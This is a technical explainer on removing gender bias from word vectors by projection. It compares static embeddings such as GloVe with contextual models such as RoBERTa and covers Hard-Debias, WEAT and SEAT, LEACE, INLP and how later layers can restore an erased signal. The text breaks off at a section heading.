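# Why removing gender bias works differently in static word embeddings and in contextual models such as RoBERTa

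## Word vectors, layer representations and the gender direction

Language software represents words as vectors, lists of numbers that a program can compare and combine. The vectors are learned from large collections of text, and along with grammar and vocabulary they reflect that text's associations between gender and occupations, abilities or temperament. Attempts to remove these associations are usually called debiasing. One of the oldest methods looks for a direction in the vector space that separates male from female words, and subtracts it from the vector of every word that should be neutral. Researchers designed this method for embeddings that store a single vector per word. Most later language software computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, which makes the method's results much less predictable. RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook AI and the University of Washington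 released in 2019, is a common test case.

### Static embeddings

A static embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, so "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. The best-known examples are word2vec (2013), GloVe (2014) and fastText, which also uses fragments of words. Their training methods differ, but all give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined a GloVe table built from 840 billion words of web text. The table has 2.2 million rows, each a vector of 300 numbers.

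Cosine similarity is the standard measure of how close two vectors are. For vectors u and v, it is the inner product u·v (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In many static embeddings, man − woman is close to king − queen, so arithmetic on the vectors can solve analogies. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec embeddings of 3 million words and phrases, trained on Google News, and found that the same arithmetic also produces the analogy in their title. Professional journalists wrote most of the training text, which makes the result harder to attribute to the cruder parts of the web.

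A static embedding has one row per word, so all uses of a word share a vector. The row for "grandfather" covers both the relative and the verb in "to grandfather a regulation". The row for "nurse" is the same in "The nurse said he was late" and "The nurse said she was late". Any gender association in the row is an average over the training text and does not change from sentence to sentence.

### How RoBERTa computes a vector

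A contextual representation is the vector a model computes for a word in a particular sentence. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) built RoBERTa by training the architecture of BERT, Google's 2018 model, for longer and on more data, over 160 gigabytes of English text. Training picks 15 percent of the word pieces in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals well from the words on both sides. The main model has 24 layers. Bias studies, including *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021), often use the smaller RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and represents each word piece by 768 numbers.

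Like a static embedding, RoBERTa starts with a table of fixed vectors. It splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a frequent word is usually one piece and a rare word several. The table, called the embedding layer, holds one vector per piece, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the piece's position in the sentence. Neither vector depends on the neighbouring words. The table contains about 38 million of the model's roughly 125 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the 12 layers that follow.

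Each layer is a transformer layer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The transformer was still the standard architecture for large language models in 2025, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer applies self-attention and then a feed-forward network.

The first is attention, which copies information between words. From each word's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. To update "nurse", it takes the inner product of the query of "nurse" with the key of every word in the sentence, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

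Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. If the weight on "he" is 0.3, the new vector for "nurse" includes 0.3 times the value of "he". Each layer of RoBERTa-base runs twelve such computations, called heads, in parallel and then merges their outputs. Each head has its own matrices and uses 64 numbers per word.

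The second is a feed-forward step, which transforms each word's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to give it more entries, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original number of entries. Because the function is nonlinear, the step can produce features that did not correspond to a direction in its input.

Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input. The vector for "nurse" therefore accumulates contributions as it passes through the layers, and an earlier contribution remains unless a later one cancels it. In BERT-type models, a rescaling called layer normalisation follows each addition, an order that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls "Post-LN". Vaswani and colleagues write the full operation as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the step's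 input and Sublayer(x) is its output.

In the two nurse sentences, the vectors for "nurse" are identical at the embedding layer because the piece and its position are the same. They differ after layer 1, where attention adds a little information from "he" in one sentence and from "she" in the other. Layer 1 also adds some information about the pronoun to the vector for "said", so at layer 2 "nurse" can get that information through "said" as well. Counting the embedding layer, RoBERTa-base produces 13 vectors for "nurse" in each sentence, and only the first is the same in both.

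In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary between sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older contextual model without transformer layers. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences fell towards the upper layers of all three models. A single best-fitting vector per word, the most that a static embedding table could store, accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation on average in every layer, after a correction for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions. Ambiguity does not explain this variation, since "the", "of" and "to" had some of the least stable vectors. The study did not include RoBERTa, but RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture and training task, so there is little reason to expect different results.

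### The gender direction and the projection

A gender direction is a vector meant to capture the difference between male and female. Researchers estimate it from contrasts such as "he" and "she", usually in one of three ways.

The simplest way to compute a gender direction is to subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and scale the result to length 1. The direction then depends entirely on these two words, including any differences between them that are unrelated to gender.

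Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred to combine ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. The vector differences between the words in each pair are not parallel, as they would be if gender were the only difference and were encoded the same way in every pair. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, each pair carries its own stereotypes, and finite text adds noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors spreads out most. The first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than the second, and they used it as the gender direction. The method can also produce a gender subspace of several directions when one seems too few.

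Another estimator of the gender direction is the difference of group means, which is the average vector of a male group minus the average vector of a female group. For matched pairs, this equals the average of the pair differences. The method doesn't require pairs, so it suits contextual models, where one group may be the vectors of sentences about men and the other the vectors of sentences about women.

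With a direction v of length 1 in hand, projection removes the part of a word vector w that lies along v:

w′ = w − (w·v)v

The number w·v measures how far w extends in the direction v, and its sign shows which end of that direction w leans towards. Suppose, in a three-dimensional toy space, that he = (5, 3, 1) and she = (2, −1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let nurse = (1, −2, 3). Then w·v = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, a lean towards the female end. Subtracting −1 times v gives w′ = (1.6, −1.2, 3). Before the subtraction, the inner product of "nurse" with "he" is 2 and with "she" 7; afterwards both are 7.4. The third coordinate is unchanged because v has no component there. Repeating the subtraction with the same v does nothing, because w′·v is already zero. To remove a subspace, one subtracts the component along each of several mutually perpendicular directions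 that span it. The formula doesn't depend on where w came from, so it applies both to a row of GloVe and to the 768 numbers from layer 7 of RoBERTa.

A single gender direction runs between male and female, so it treats gender as binary. Most research on these methods also treats gender as binary and works on English. In *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, Stańczak (2023) lists a wider range of meanings of gender, including a person's own identity, its expression and the expectations of others, and argues for studies beyond English because gender oppression takes different forms in different cultures. In languages with grammatical gender, most nouns carry a gender marker that has nothing to do with people, a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues left open.

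### Gender information, stereotype and Hard-Debias

"Mother" is female by definition, but a vector that places "nurse" on the female side reflects a stereotype, or at least the makeup of the profession. A useful debiasing method should remove the gender association from "nurse" and keep it for "mother", because translation, search and matching pronouns to people all depend on distinguishing "mother" from "father".

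The geometry of word vectors alone does not distinguish words that are gendered by definition from words that fit a gender stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for examples of both, such as "waitress" for the first kind and "sewing" and "football" for the second. They then applied a crude rule that labeled a word female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he", and male otherwise. The rule matched the crowd workers' judgments for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotypical ones. Because the same direction captures both kinds of association, someone has to decide, using information beyond the vectors, which words may keep their component along it.

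Hard-Debias, the procedure that Bolukbasi and colleagues built on this geometry, uses a word list to separate gender-specific words from neutral ones. The team collected 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier on them to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the full table. All other words count as neutral. The team acknowledged that some of the choices were matters of judgement, since some women have beards, some rabbis are women, and "nursing" can mean either a profession or feeding a baby. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that if the classifier wrongly marks a stereotyped word as gender-specific, the word is not debiased at all.

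Two steps follow. Neutralise applies the projection to every neutral word and rescales the result to length 1. Equalise deals with pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. These keep their gender, but they may also differ in ways unrelated to v; in the original table "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother", and only part of that gap lies along the gender direction. The step averages the two vectors, removes the gender component of the average to get a common part c, and places the pair symmetrically around it:

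c + √(1 − |c|²) v and c − √(1 − |c|²) v

Both new vectors have length 1. A neutralised word w has no component along v, so its inner product with either vector is w·c, and "babysit" ends up exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". This also removes harmless differences, such as the one that makes "to grandfather a regulation" more likely than "to grandmother a regulation". The same paper offers a softer variant that removes less of the bias to stay closer to the original vectors, but Hard-Debias, which cut the share of analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped from 19 to 6 percent, became the reference point.

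A word list suits static embeddings, which give each word a single vector, but it suits contextual models poorly because the same word's vector can reflect information about gender in one sentence and a stereotype in another. In "The nurse said she was late", "she" indicates that the nurse is a woman, and a model that could not connect the two words would process English less accurately. In "The nurse was late", the same female lean in the vector for "nurse" would be a stereotype. Kaneko and Bollegala similarly describe the bias of a contextual vector as a function of both the word and its surroundings.

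### WEAT and SEAT

To judge whether a subtraction worked, researchers need a measure of bias. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled on a reaction-time test from psychology, compares cosine similarities between sets of words. Its building block is the association score of a word w with two attribute sets A and B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

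With male words in A and female words in B, a positive score means that w lies closer to the male words. The test computes this score for every word in two target sets X and Y, such as mathematics words and arts words. The effect size is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both sets; it cannot exceed 2. To get a p-value, the test repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two random halves and calculates the fraction of reshuffles in which the difference exceeds the original.

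Three of the tests concern gender, and later work refers to them by number. Test 6 pairs male and female first names with career and family words, test 7 pairs mathematics and arts with male and female words, and test 8 does the same for science and arts. In GloVe, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found effect sizes of 1.81, 1.06 and 1.24, all in the stereotypical direction. Psychologists call 0.8 a large effect, but the comparison is loose because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which carries such tests over to other European languages, warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are arranged in the space.

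Contextual models have no single vector for "nurse" to put into the formula. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They inserted each word into bland template sentences, such as "This is Katie.", had the model reduce every sentence to one vector, and applied the WEAT formulas to those vectors. On test 6, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for the large version of BERT.

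May and colleagues stress that the test can detect bias but cannot establish its absence, so their result does not show that BERT is nearly free of the association. Their own numbers also give reason for doubt, since tests 7 and 8 probe almost the same stereotype, yet BERT's p-value was 0.00001 on the first and 0.14 on the second. Kaneko and Bollegala later ran test 6 on the smaller, base versions of the models and obtained 1.04 for BERT and 1.21 for RoBERTa. One possible problem that May and colleagues name is the use of cosine similarity, and Ethayarajh's finding that contextual vectors crowd into a narrow cone gives this idea some support. SEAT is especially awkward as evidence that debiasing succeeded, because a non-significant score could mean either that the bias was removed or that the test is too insensitive to detect it. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024)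 notes that the scores of SentenceDebias, a method that projects a gender subspace out of BERT's final sentence vector, were not statistically significant and so could not prove a reduction.

### One subtraction, two kinds of model

A developer using GloVe can subtract the gender direction from the row for "nurse" and save the table, and every system built on that table will receive the altered row. RoBERTa produces 13 vectors for each occurrence of the word, and all but the first depend on the rest of the sentence, so the developer must first choose which to change. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that projection methods for static embeddings "cannot be directly applied" to contextual ones because so many parameters interact that it is not obvious which of them produce a given word's bias. The same subtraction can still be computed for any vector at any layer, but its effects can differ between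 the two kinds of model.

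## Theory: what removing one direction guarantees

Projecting out a direction gives the same mathematical guarantee for a row of GloVe as for a vector from layer 7 of RoBERTa. Applications use the GloVe row directly, but RoBERTa passes the layer-7 vector through more layers before producing an output, and the guarantee doesn't cover what those layers compute.

### Linear guardedness

A set of vectors linearly guards gender if no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than a constant guess, which gives the same answer for every vector. A linear classifier computes a score a·x + b from a vector x. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for any loss function that is convex in the score, such as log loss, the usual choice for training classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a set of vectors linearly guards gender exactly when every gender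 group has the same mean vector.

With two groups, one projection is enough to make the means equal. Let d be the difference of group means, male minus female, and let v = d/|d|. Projection is a linear operation, so it acts on the group means just as it acts on single vectors. The difference between the new means is

d − (d·v)v = d − |d|v = 0

Every linear score now has the same average in both groups. For a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every score with the common average therefore never increases the loss, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the group means differ, a classifier that puts a small weight on the difference has a lower loss than the constant guess.

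The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, so a linear classifier can still score above chance. Suppose three male vectors have the values −1, −1 and 2 on some axis, and three female vectors have 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so logistic regression cannot use this axis to reduce its loss. Yet a rule that labels positive values female and negative values male classifies four of the six vectors correctly.

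### Principal components, INLP and RLACE

Bolukbasi and colleagues define the gender direction as the first principal component of the differences between word pairs. Removing it does not guarantee equal group means, because the differences may be largest along an axis where they have opposite signs and cancel out. For example, if two pairs have male-minus-female differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average difference is (1, 0). The squared differences add up to 2 on the first axis and 18 on the second, so the first principal component is the second axis. Removing it leaves the entire gap between the group means in place.

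Real embeddings are less extreme, but the first component still leaves a good deal out. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) analysed GloVe, word2vec and fastText in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*. The first component accounted for about 48 percent of the variance in the pair differences, and the first five for nearly 80 percent. Removing the first component reduced the average lean of neutral words along the gender direction almost to zero, which is close to true by construction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Kresin and colleagues conclude that associations are spread over many dimensions. However, they tested only principal components, so some of the remaining association may be a difference of means that those components missed.

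Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets its directions from classifiers. It trains a linear classifier to separate male from female vectors and takes the classifier's weight vector θ. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, write the update of each vector x as

x − (x·θ / θ·θ) θ

INLP then trains a new classifier on the updated vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until new classifiers perform close to chance.

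INLP often takes many rounds, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why. INLP usually trains a support vector machine, which places its boundary in the widest gap between the groups. The vectors near the boundary determine its direction, and those deeper inside each group have little or no influence. The group means can therefore still differ after the projection, and the next classifier detects part of the remaining difference.

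Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead propose mean projection, which removes the difference of group means directly. On GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words, it needed one projection to guard gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP produced lower scores on WEAT tests 6 and 7, but the scores improved in the same way when the team followed mean projection with projections along random directions. INLP's apparent advantage on those tests therefore came from removing more dimensions, regardless of which ones.

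Removing a property from a contextual model can severely damage other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information from BERT. For a property with 41 classes, INLP used 779 projections and mean projection used 41. BERT's accuracy at predicting words dropped from 94 percent to 9 percent after INLP and to 79 percent after mean projection. Projecting along 779 random directions lowered accuracy even further than INLP, to 5 percent, so the drop after INLP is very weak evidence about whether BERT uses the grammatical property.

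For two groups, removing one direction is enough to achieve linear guardedness on any dataset. The number of INLP steps is therefore a poor estimate of how many dimensions encode gender. Success with one direction also doesn't prove that gender is one-dimensional, because linear guardedness depends only on the two groups' means.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) fixes in advance how many directions to remove. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender while adjusting the projection to raise that classifier's loss, aiming for a projection under which even the best linear classifier does badly. RLACE usually needs to remove far fewer directions than INLP, but it finds them by gradient-based optimisation rather than an exact formula.

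### The LEACE formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. Belrose and colleagues derived it as a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

- μ is the mean of all the vectors, male and female together.
- W is a whitening matrix. It rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It is the pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse) of the square root of the covariance matrix Σ.
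- P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with gender. These are the columns of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ holds the covariance of each vector entry with the gender label. Two groups give one direction.
- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

Read from right to left, the formula centres x, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with gender, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x.

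With two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [d·Σ⁺(x − μ) / d·Σ⁺d] d

where d is again the difference of the group means and Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix. Both LEACE and mean projection move every vector along d, but by different amounts. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and suppose the group means differ only on the first. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to 0 for every word. LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of the first from information whose mean is the same in both groups. The average squared change is 1 for mean projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

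Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's final vectors for short biographies. Of the methods they tried, only LEACE reduced linear classifiers' gender predictions to chance while changing the vectors only slightly. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

### When projection equals training on an unbiased corpus

For static embeddings, a stronger result than linear guardedness connects the subtraction to the training text. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) start from the fact that GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec both implicitly factorise a matrix. Each entry M(w, x) is a statistic based on how often words w and x occur near each other. Training adjusts word vectors w and context vectors x_c to make their inner products w·x_c reproduce these entries.

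They call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair such as (man, woman) if M(w, man) = M(w, woman). Their theorem holds that if one subtracts from w its projection onto the space spanned by the pair differences, the matrix rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased in exactly this sense. The proof is short. If the factorisation is exact and every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector, then for a pair (x, y)

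M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c) = λ w·(x − y)

Projection makes w·(x − y) zero, so the two entries become equal. In the earlier three-dimensional toy space, the subtraction gave "nurse" an inner product of 7.4 with both "he" and "she". Under the theorem's assumptions, an embedding would learn equal inner products from text in which "nurse" had the same co-occurrence statistic with each pronoun.

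The conditions are demanding:

- The embedding must factorise a co-occurrence matrix without error, which a table of 300 numbers per word can't do exactly for millions of words.
- The context vectors must be a fixed multiple of the word vectors.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to length 1 beforehand, because their lengths carry information about the matrix. Bolukbasi and colleagues do rescale them.
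- The subtraction must remove the full span of the pair differences and not just their first principal component.
- The result covers only the listed pairs. Removing man − woman doesn't guarantee anything about policeman − policewoman, since the two differences needn't be parallel.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the last condition may explain why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a few word pairs. Their definition also counts "mother" as biased, so the method still needs a word list.

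The theorem doesn't carry over to RoBERTa because RoBERTa has no fixed co-occurrence matrix to rebuild. Its prediction for a hidden word depends on the whole sentence, processed through 12 layers of non-linear steps, so changing one vector isn't equivalent to changing one row of co-occurrence statistics. The closest equivalent is editing the last vector before prediction so that "he" and "she" always receive equal scores. That corresponds to text in which the two pronouns are interchangeable everywhere, even in sentences about someone's mother, and a model trained on such text would be worse at English.

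### New sentences and the fitting sample

Linear guardedness holds for the vectors on which a developer fitted the edit. With a static embedding, those can be the same vectors that the application will use. RoBERTa computes new vectors for every new sentence, so the developer fits the edit on a sample, and it may not generalise to other sentences.

Part of the problem is sampling error. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the original signal is strong, the squared difference of means that remains on new data, measured after whitening, is roughly proportional to D/n. D is the number of entries per vector, and n is the number of examples in the fitting sample. For RoBERTa-base, which has D = 768, D/n is 0.77 with a thousand examples and below 0.001 with a million.

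Estimating v from more text of the same kind doesn't help if the model is run on a different kind of text. A developer might estimate v from template sentences and then run the model on biographies, where the difference of means is some other vector d′. Projection leaves d′ − (d′·v)v, which is zero only if d′ is parallel to v. The direction may also differ between words in the same sentence, so one estimated from the vectors for "he" and "she" may not match the difference between the vectors for "nurse" in a sentence about a man and in one about a woman.

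### Information that linear classifiers miss

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ. The standard example is based on XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose the male vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in equal numbers, and the female vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also in equal numbers. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every male vector and −1 for every female vector, so gender is still fully recoverable.

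A feed-forward step can recover gender from these vectors. For example, one unit can receive x₁ + x₂ and another −x₁ − x₂, with each outputting its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 for every male vector and 0 for every female one. Gender then lies along a single direction again, and any later linear operation can use it. RoBERTa's units apply a smoother function, but the same principle holds.

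Experiments on real models confirm that much nonlinear gender information remains after linear removal. Iskander and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify gender from RoBERTa's vectors for biographies. It was right 97 percent of the time before any edit, 81 percent after INLP and 91 percent after RLACE. They found the same weakness in GloVe, so it isn't limited to contextual models. But GloVe has no later layers that could make the remaining information linear again; only an application built on it could do that.

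Erasing the non-linear part as well is much harder. The two groups must have the same distribution, not just the same mean (Saillenfest, 2026, *MUtE*). Mapping every vector to one point would achieve this but destroy all other information, so a useful method must also keep as much of that information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) derives the maximum that can survive perfect erasure and gives a method that achieves perfect erasure, but the method assumes a known distribution over finitely many vectors. *MUtE* extends the idea to continuous distributions by mapping both groups onto a common distribution, which requires knowing which group each vector belongs to. If a classifier has to predict the group, it will sometimes be wrong where the groups overlap, and the erasure will no longer be exact.

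*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also gives a conditional guarantee. Its method trains a network to reconstruct the original vectors from a code that is independent of the concept. Protection is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept in the whole population, not only in the sample. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method could block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They point out that, in the worst case, a vector could contain information about the concept in encrypted form.

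In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that non-linear classifiers could still identify gender from BERT's vectors for biographies after the best earlier method had been applied. The classifiers scored 8 points above chance, and 14 points above chance when BERT had first been trained further to recognise professions. Their own method, Obliviator, brought a range of non-linear classifiers close to chance in steps, but it also made predictions of the profession less accurate. This loss was mild for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model, when the method could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models separate gender and profession more cleanly, and that the trade-off depends partly on the model. The result is encouraging, but it concerns the final vector of a text, after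 which no further layers of the model run.

### How later layers restore the signal

Editing a middle layer raises a further problem, because attention can copy gender information back from neighbouring words. Suppose that the first coordinate of each vector represents gender, with positive values on the female side, and that a developer has just projected it out everywhere. In "The nurse said she was late", both "nurse" and "she" now have 0 on that coordinate. But "she" still has 1.5 on a second coordinate that correlates with gender in ordinary text. In the next layer, "nurse" attends to "she" with weight 0.5, and the value matrix sends the second coordinate to the first with a gain of 0.8. The attention step adds

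0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6

to the gender coordinate of "nurse". The residual connection adds this to the existing 0, so "nurse" is back at 0.6. If "he" has −1.5 on the second coordinate, "nurse" ends up at −0.6 in the matching sentence about a man, and the gap between the two sentences is 1.2. Nothing comparable can happen in a static table, where the row for "nurse" never takes in anything from the row for "she".

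The example works only if the second coordinate still differs between male and female contexts, which happens if the developer removed a principal component or fitted the direction on other words. If the two groups had the same mean on every coordinate, their means would stay equal after multiplication by the value matrix, because that operation is linear. But a transformer layer also contains non-linear operations, including the softmax that sets the attention weights, layer normalisation and the feed-forward step. Any of these can turn other differences between the groups into a new difference in means.

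Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured this kind of recovery for parts of speech in BERT. They used INLP to remove the distinction between nouns, verbs and other classes at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on those layers. Removal at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points compared with an unedited model. Removal in the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points, perhaps because the model had fewer layers left in which to rebuild the information.

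These figures come from runs in which BERT's input included every word. When the team hid the word being classified, the pattern reversed, and after removal at layer 2 no later probe scored above about 42 percent. This may be because BERT can infer again that "table" is usually a noun as long as it can identify the word. Removed information therefore often returns in later layers, but not always. For gender, a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence could make recovery possible in the same way.

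### Concept scrubbing

One response is to erase the signal at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE on the vectors that enter the first layer, apply it, and run the edited vectors through that layer. They then fit a new edit on the output, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting every layer's edit from a single run of the original model is simpler, but it can leave part of the difference of means in place when all the edits are switched on together. The edit at layer 1 changes what layer 2 receives, so the difference of means at layer 2 may point in another direction. Suppose this difference is (4, 3) in the original model, which gives v = (0.8, 0.6), but (0, 3) after layer 1 is edited. Projecting out v leaves (−1.44, 1.92), which has length 2.4, so the old direction removes only a fifth of the difference's length. A direction fitted after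 the layer 1 edit would remove all of it.

INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because the damage accumulates. According to Belrose and colleagues, using INLP at several layers makes a model's output become gibberish. In an experiment on a single BERT layer with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left classifiers above chance, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

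The scrubbing experiment also concerned parts of speech, not gender. The team applied it to seven language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 160 million to 30 billion parameters, and used about 4.2 million tokens (words or word pieces) to fit the edits. They measured how well each model predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the smallest LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing random subspaces of the same size at each layer left it at 0.69, so the increase wasn't due to the loss of dimensions alone. SAL, a related method that ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24.

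Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. After the edits, however, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. That suggests the edits disrupted more than grammar, since a model without grammatical information could still use those frequencies. The team calls for tests with much narrower concepts and with measures of behaviour. Gender would be such a concept, and with two groups, erasing it would remove one dimension per layer instead of 17.

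### The direction that the output reads

Even an edit to the final vector can leave the prediction biased if the removed direction differs from the one that determines the prediction. To fill in a hidden pronoun, a model scores each candidate by the dot product of the final vector h with that candidate's output vector. Ignoring constant terms, the difference between the scores (logits) of "she" and "he" is h·(u_she − u_he), where u_she and u_he are their output vectors. Let g be the unit vector in the direction of u_she − u_he.

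Suppose the gender signal in h is s·g, so that it lies exactly along this output direction. The developer removes a different direction v, with cosine c between v and g. The signal becomes s(g − cv), and its component along g is

s(1 − c²)

A share 1 − c² of the logit gap therefore remains. With c = 0.6, 64 percent of the gap remains even though the vector no longer has any component along v. Even c = 0.9 leaves 19 percent. A developer could easily end up with such a v by estimating it at another layer, from isolated words or from different sentences. Estimating v as the difference of group means in the final vectors would avoid the problem for that sample. Removing v would then make the group means equal, and because the logit gap is a linear score, its average would be the same in both groups.

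Editing a language model's input vectors has a related weakness. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that erases knowledge from a model this way. Some models, such as Gemma, use the same table of vectors for input and output. If a developer edits only the input side, the output side still has the original vectors, and an attacker could copy them back.

### Removing gender while keeping occupation

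An edit that equalises the overall averages for men and women will generally create a difference between men and women within an occupation, because occupation and gender are associated in real text. This limit applies even when the sample is representative and the application is linear.

Suppose a collection of biographies covers only nurses and surgeons, and 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are nurses. Suppose also that a linear "nurse score" places nurses one point above surgeons among both women and men. If surgeons of both genders averaged 0, women would average 0.8 and men 0.2. Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average for both genders. To keep the one-point separation, the score must therefore be 0.6 points lower for women than for men in the same occupation, which makes a female nurse look less like a nurse than a male nurse does.

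He and colleagues proved more generally that if the task label and the protected attribute are associated, vectors that retain a linear signal for the task cannot guard the attribute both overall and within each task class. The proof applies to any vectors. In their experiments on four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the protected attribute remained detectable within task classes after LEACE.

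This may help to explain a result for BERT in the *LEACE* study. The team compared how often a classifier correctly recognised the profession of women and of men in the same profession. LEACE cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, and the gap widened again to 0.158. The new classifier had found other features that predict the profession and also differ between women and men in the same profession.

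He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the gender groups' means within each task class but leaves the overall association between gender and task class unchanged. On biographies, it would make male and female nurses indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but the vectors would still reflect that most of the nurses are women. To apply it, a developer needs labels for both gender and occupation and must choose the vectors' task in advance, but a general-purpose model like RoBERTa has no single task.

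## Measurements of static vectors before and after projection

Static embeddings have no later layers that could restore what a projection removes, so researchers can judge the projection by measuring the edited vectors. Their results range from almost complete removal of gender bias to very little removal, mostly because they measure bias in different ways.

### Direct and associative bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues separate two kinds of bias. Direct bias is an association between a neutral word and explicitly gendered words, as when "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". They measure it by the average size of the cosine between the neutral words and the gender direction g:

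DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)| over all neutral words w

The result for 327 occupations in the Google News vectors was 0.08. Associative bias, also called indirect bias, is a similarity between two neutral words that arises from gender. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because text associates both receptionists and softball with women.

Projection sets w·g to zero for every neutral word, so direct bias, the average above, becomes zero whatever else the vectors contain. A fall in direct bias therefore shows little more than that the subtraction was done correctly. Checking whether projection works on static embeddings in a stronger sense requires tests that don't use the removed direction.

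### The original evaluation of Hard-Debias

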